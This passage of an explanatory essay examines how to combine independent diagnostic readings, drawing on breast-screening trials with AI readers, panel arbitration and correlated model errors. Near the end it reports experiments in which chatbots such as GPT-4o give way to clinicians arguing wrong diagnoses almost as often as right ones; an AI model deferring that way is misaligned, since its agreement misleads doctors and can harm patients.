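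Most of that benefit can be recovered, because the seal has to hold only until both first answers are locked. The clinician can then show the model their full reasoning and ask for a second analysis. The prompting remedies described earlier, such as adding a statement of uncertainty, would be useful at this stage, when the model can see the clinician's opinion. The software should label the second analysis as informed by the clinician and keep the model's first list beside it, so that the clinician can still see that list if the model defers to their argument.

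## How should two separate readings be combined?

Two sealed first reads leave a doctor with two answers and no rule for merging them. Breast screening has long experience of this, because European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Suppose each of them misses 20% of cancers. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the second radiologist copies the first half the time and reads independently otherwise, both miss

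0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12%.

The copying reader still misses 20% of cancers overall, so a hospital that audited its readers one at a time would notice nothing.

A second reader also adds false alarms. If each radiologist independently flags 5% of healthy women, and the programme recalls every woman whom either of them flags, it recalls 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of healthy women. Recalling only the women whom both radiologists flag avoids this increase but misses many more cancers.

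| Rule (independent readers) | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reader decides | 20% | 5% |
| Recall if either reader flags | 4% | 9.75% |
| Recall only if both flag | 36% | 0.25% |

Among 10,000 women of whom 60 have cancer, recalling every woman flagged by either of two readers finds about 10 more cancers than using one reader, but also recalls about 470 more healthy women. Programmes therefore add arbitration, in which people review the examinations that at least one reader flagged, or only those on which the readers disagreed. At one Stockholm hospital, at least one of two radiologists flagged 4,104 of 55,581 women. A discussion between two radiologists cut this to 1,629 recalls, which led to 250 cancer diagnoses.

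According to *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023), double reading with arbitration finds 6–15% more cancers than a single reader. In the example, the "either" rule raises detection from 80% to 96%, a gain of 20%, but if the second reader copies the first reader half the time, detection rises only to 88%, a gain of 10%. The gains in real programmes are closer to the second figure. They fall short of 20% partly because arbitration discards a few cancers along with the false alarms, and partly because the two readers make some of the same mistakes.

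### Sealed readers can miss the same cancers

Readers who never see each other's answers can still miss the same cancers, because some are hard for everyone to spot. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for a rough check. Two radiologists and an AI program separately read the mammograms of 15,356 women in Germany, and at least one of the three flagged each of the 115 breast cancers that the screening found. On average, a radiologist missed 23.5% of these. If the radiologists' mistakes were unrelated, both would have missed 5.5%, or about six cancers, but the actual pairs missed 10. The gap of four cancers could be due to chance, but it is probably an underestimate because the 115 exclude every cancer that all three readers missed.

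The overlap between radiologists' mistakes and AI's is clearer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) reports that one commercial program gave its highest score to the mammograms for 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but for only 44.5% of interval cancers, which are found after a negative screen and before the next one. If the program's mistakes were unrelated to the radiologists', the two percentages would be about the same.

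Many interval cancers were invisible or absent at screening, and no way of combining readings can detect those. About 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, according to earlier studies that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

Still, an AI that fails on different cases than a radiologist does can be a more useful partner than a second radiologist. In the German study, the AI flagged 13 of 14 invasive lobular cancers, which the average radiologist caught only half the time. It did somewhat worse than the average radiologist on triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, flagging eight of 12 against about 10. The numbers are tiny, but this difference may help explain why Lehnen and colleagues want to keep human readers.

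### Three ways to add AI to screening

Three large European studies combined AI with radiologists in quite different ways. They differed most in what the radiologist could see before making a judgement.

| Study | Visible before the first judgement | When the AI's finding appears | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScreenTrustCAD (Sweden) | Nothing from the AI or the other radiologist | In the consensus discussion | Two radiologists together |
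| PRAIM (Germany) | A "normal" tag on examinations the AI rates as clearly unsuspicious | After the radiologist has judged the examination unsuspicious | The radiologist, then a consensus conference |
| MASAI (Sweden) | The AI's risk score | After a first look at the images without marks | One or two radiologists, who can ask for a consensus meeting |

ScreenTrustCAD (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*) comes closest to the sealed reads described in the last section. Two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of the 55,581 Stockholm women without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged an examination, it went to a consensus discussion in which the radiologists could see all of the AI's output.

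Because all three read every examination, the researchers could work out what different pairs would have achieved. One radiologist plus the AI led to 261 cancer diagnoses, against 250 for two radiologists (a ratio of 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The mixed pair flagged 21% more women but recalled 4% fewer after discussion. So the AI and a radiologist disagreed more often than two radiologists did, and discussion removed the extra false alarms.

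However, the mixed pair never worked alone. When the AI and the second radiologist flagged a woman and the first did not, the panel knew that a radiologist had also flagged her, which it would not have known in a programme with only one radiologist. The study also had no separate groups of women to follow up, so it cannot show whether the mixed pair leads to fewer interval cancers.

The PRAIM study hid the AI's output from radiologists for only part of the reading. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied 461,818 women at 12 German sites, where 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use AI software. When they used it, a "safety net" alerted them only after they had judged an examination unsuspicious that the AI considered highly suspicious. The alert showed where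 to look and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The safety net follows the old second-reader rule for CAD, but the software now enforces it.

Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and changed their minds 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156. Nobody yet knows how many of the women in those cases had cancer, because the study ended too early to count interval cancers.

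The "normal" tag works the other way round, since radiologists could see it in their list of cases before opening the images. The AI gave it to 59% of examinations in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may reduce unnecessary recalls by exploiting automation bias. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. This doesn't prove carelessness, because easy cases deserve less time. But for 107,769 women, both radiologists used the AI software and could see the same tag, so a wrong tag could mislead them both. Radiologists did find 20 cancers in examinations tagged "normal".

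With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. Those figures are adjusted, and the raw ones are closer (6.4 and 6.0). The adjustment matters because some radiologists used the AI software for examinations tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, which shifted cancers into the comparison group. The correction is reasonable and held up in many checks, but the study did not randomly assign women to the two groups.

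MASAI did randomise, but its readings were the least separate of the three. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. All the radiologists knew the score, and they looked at the images first without the AI's marks and then with any it had made. The second radiologist could also see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region. The instructions were to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Lång and colleagues write that they meant to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI", since a low score should make radiologists less ready to recall and a high score more ready.

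Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the trial's final results, for 105,915 women, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The small difference in interval cancers mentioned earlier (1.55 per 1,000 with AI against 1.76 without) gave a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as the trial was designed to do, but did not establish a decrease. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with the same specificity (98.5%). Earlier results had shown that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

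*AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) reports that screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, in groups of almost equal size. Interval cancers numbered 82 with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI therefore found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. The other extra cancers also raised sensitivity, though many would perhaps have been found at the next screening, in which case the earlier diagnosis may have helped, and some might never have caused trouble.

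MASAI is good evidence that radiologists who see an accurate AI's output while they read can do at least as well as two radiologists without it. But the trial compared two complete screening procedures, neither of which kept the readings separate, so hiding the AI's scores might have made the results better or worse. The AI also never received the radiologists' opinions, so no loop of mutual deference could form. The trial therefore provides little evidence about a chatbot that reads the doctor's opinion.

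More direct evidence on the effect of the scores may be coming. In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, Lång told Allegretto that the team is running the same AI on the control group's mammograms. They can then compare radiologists who knew the score with radiologists who did not, on examinations with similar scores.

### What panels do with a flag that only the AI raised

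Arbitration is useful only if the panel gives each reader's flag the weight it deserves. Panels are reluctant to act on a flag raised only by the AI. For the Stockholm and German studies, subtracting the results for two radiologists from those for all three readers gives the outcomes for women flagged only by the AI.

| Examinations that only the AI flagged | Stockholm | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
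| Flags | 1,898 | 861 |
| Recalled by the panel | 87 (4.6%) | 149 (17%) |
| Cancers found | 19 | 10 |
| Cancers per 100 recalls | 22 | 7 |
| Cancers per 1,000 flags | 10 | 12 |

Dembrower's team later compared the Stockholm recalls by who had flagged the examination, and AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the results. When one radiologist alone had flagged an examination, the panel recalled 14.2% of the women, about three times the rate when only the AI had. Yet only 3.4% of the women recalled after a radiologist's flag had cancer, compared with 22% after an AI flag. Panels seem to have required much stronger signs of cancer before acting on a flag from the AI. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that panels were more likely to dismiss these flags because they knew two radiologists had already passed the images.

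The German figures weaken the impression that this was a harmful prejudice. The German panels recalled AI-only flags nearly four times as often as the Stockholm panels and found about the same number of cancers per flag, so the Stockholm panels may have dismissed mostly false alarms. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different programs and thresholds. The researchers also point out that the AI-only cases may have shown signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, which could explain the panels' decisions without mistrust.

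In the Stockholm data, agreement between the AI and one radiologist, reading separately, was a far better sign of cancer than agreement between two radiologists that the AI did not share. Of the women whom both radiologists but not the AI flagged, the panel recalled 57.2%, and 2.5% of those recalled had cancer, or about 1.4% of the whole group. Of the women whom the AI and only one radiologist flagged, the panel recalled 38.6%, and 25% of those recalled had cancer, or about 9.7% of the group. The true gap is, if anything, larger, because the panel sent a smaller share of the second group for the tests that could reveal a cancer.

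A large British study checked flags against a longer follow-up. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres and replaced the second reader's decision with that of a Google AI system. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases. With 39 months of follow-up, the researchers knew which women later developed cancer.

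Before arbitration, the human reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the women with interval cancers, about twice the 15.4% that two human readers had flagged. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%, so the gap had shrunk from 17 percentage points to 2.9. The panels had overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, 80 of whom were diagnosed between screenings or at the next one.

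The panels had reason to doubt the AI. They also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms, about 25 for each cancer they dismissed. The researchers could check where the AI had marked the mammogram in 84 of the 93 women whose cancers were dismissed. It had marked the wrong place in 36 of them, and both the cancer and something else in another 20. The readers also often had older mammograms to compare, which the AI did not analyse, and a shadow that hasn't changed is a fair reason for doubt.

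Panels sometimes wrongly dismiss flags even when no AI is involved. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (2022) found, in a programme with two human readers, that women whose examinations a panel had discussed and dismissed were more likely to develop cancer later than women whom both readers had passed. A dismissed flag is therefore still a sign of higher risk, and a programme could act on it, for instance by inviting those women back sooner.

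Panels might also judge flags more evenly if they did not know whether the AI or a colleague had raised them. In both Stockholm and London, the panel could tell. Software could show every mark in the same style and reveal its source only after the panel had voted. This would be easy to test. But a panel that knew the AI marked too many harmless calcifications, for example, could not use that knowledge to discount its marks when voting.

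Separate reading also moves work into arbitration. At the London centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the number of arbitrated cases rose from 891 to 2,158. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time there would still fall by 36% if one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary reads. The number of disagreements depends largely on the AI's threshold, which can drift. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the same Google system needed recalibrating when researchers ran it at 12 live sites.

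### Combining written diagnoses

A mammogram reader chooses between recall and no recall, but two written answers can each list several diagnoses in a different order, so the "either" and "both" rules must be adapted. The "either" rule would mean investigating every condition on either list. In Everett's trial the physician named three diagnoses and the model five, so doctors could have to investigate eight conditions per patient, most of which the patient would not have. The "both" rule would drop embolism whenever the doctor had not thought of it, which defeats the purpose of consulting the model. A sensible compromise is to apply the "either" rule only to conditions that are dangerous if missed and that a test can confirm, and to let the rest wait.

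Written diagnosis usually has no panel either, so the doctor who gave one of the answers also decides between them. The endocrinology study in the last section shows how poorly this can work. The specialists' first choice was right in 35% of cases, and the AI system PULSE's was right in 57%. At least one of them was therefore right in at least 57% of cases, and in 72% if their mistakes were unrelated. Yet after seeing both answers, the specialists were right in only about 52% of cases, fewer than if they had adopted PULSE's answer every time.

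One remedy is to show the doctor when the AI is likely to be wrong. The Lahore researchers who had tested doctors with flawed ChatGPT recommendations tried this in a 2026 trial of 72 physicians. They gave the physicians information about the model's accuracy and a traffic light derived from three other models. Together the two cues raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points, a worthwhile gain given that software could add such cues automatically. Because this result is for both cues combined, it does not show how much the traffic light would achieve alone.

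### Do other models give independent checks?

A warning light based on other models can flag a mistake only if those models do not make the same mistake. Suppose one model advises the doctor, three others check it, and each is wrong in 20% of cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three checkers are wrong in only 0.8% of the cases where the adviser is wrong.

Now suppose that a quarter of cases are hard, and that each model is wrong in 65% of the hard cases and 5% of the others. Each is still wrong 20% of the time overall, and none has copied another. But about 81% of the adviser's mistakes now fall on hard cases, where all three checkers are wrong together 27% of the time. As a result, all three are wrong in about 22% of the cases where the adviser is wrong, about 28 times as often as before. If they also name the same wrong disease as the adviser, the doctor sees a green light beside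 more than a fifth of the adviser's mistakes.

These numbers are invented, but some evidence suggests that the same questions are hard for different models. In experiments by Ping and colleagues, how readily a model gave in to a false claim depended more on the question than on the model. Models also learn from much of the same text, and a rare disease that is scarce in one training set is likely to be scarce in another.

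Testing a traffic light with planted errors makes it look better than it is. When researchers insert a mistake into one model's recommendation, as the Lahore group did in its first trial, nothing causes the other models to make the same mistake. But a model's own mistakes often come from something in the case, such as a misleading X-ray, that can mislead the other models too.

The doctor's opinion can be another shared cause. A doctor who types "probably pneumonia" into three different chatbots may get three matching answers that all rely on that guess. Like the first model, the checking models should therefore receive only the facts.

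Other models are still worth consulting even when their agreement is uninformative, because a red light shows the doctor that competent systems differ on the case. A hospital can also measure how much the models' errors overlap by running its candidate models on a few hundred past cases with known diagnoses and counting how often a second model is wrong when the first one is. If that rate is close to the second model's ordinary error rate, the second model is a real check on the first. A hospital that chooses the most accurate checker and ignores the overlap could easily pick the model most like the adviser.

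### What to do when the readings disagree

When a clinician disagrees with GPT-4o, getting it to agree provides almost no evidence that the clinician is right. In experiments by Lopez and colleagues, clinicians argued for right and wrong diagnoses, and GPT-4o gave way in 100% of cases when the clinician was right and in 97% when the clinician was wrong. Its agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.97 = 1.03, so a doctor who was 50% sure before the argument should be 51% sure after winning it.

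GPT-5 without extra reasoning gave way in 86.4% and 45.7% of cases, a ratio of 1.9, which would raise the doctor's confidence from 50% to 65%. With extra reasoning, it gave way in about 27% and 6.5% of cases, a ratio of about 4, which would raise it to 80%. A concession from a model that rarely gives way is therefore informative, but doctors rarely know which kind of model they are using.

Compare this with a test. Suppose a CT scan detects 90% of clots and wrongly reports one in 5% of patients who have none. If the doctor thinks a clot is 50% likely, a positive scan raises this to 95% and a negative one lowers it to about 10%. The scan's result does not depend on how well anyone argued. A reasonable rule for disagreements is therefore to look for new evidence before debating any further with the same model:

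1. **Compare the facts.** The doctor may know something the model never received, or the model may have picked up a result that the doctor overlooked. Many disagreements should end here.
2. **Find what would separate the two answers.** The model can help with this by listing findings that would be expected with a clot but not with pneumonia. The doctor then examines the patient again or orders the test.
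3. **Ask a blinded colleague if no suitable test exists.** The colleague should get the facts and neither opinion. If time is short and the colleague has to choose between the two diagnoses, the doctor should not say which one came from the AI.
4. **Return to the model with the new facts.** A fresh session keeps the earlier argument out of its answer.

A version of the third step already exists in breast screening. Hall (2026) describes a workflow for general radiologists in which, if the AI flags an examination as suspicious but the radiologist does not recall the patient, a breast imaging expert reviews it. The radiologist therefore doesn't have to resolve the disagreement alone.

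Tests have drawbacks, such as the radiation from a CT scan, so the rule should apply only when the two answers would lead to different treatment and one of them is dangerous to miss. If they differ only over which of two harmless viruses caused a cold, the doctor can leave the question unsettled. If a delay would be riskier than treatment, the doctor may have to treat for the dangerous condition while waiting for the result.

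A rule for resolving disagreements cannot catch errors when both readers make the same mistake. Screening programmes learn about many of these errors because cancer registries record women who fall ill after a negative screen. Hospitals have no comparable record for a missed clot in a patient who went home and then saw a different doctor. To find some of them, hospitals could send a small random sample of agreed cases to a colleague who knows neither answer. That would also show how often the doctor and the model are wrong together, which all the arithmetic in this section depends on.
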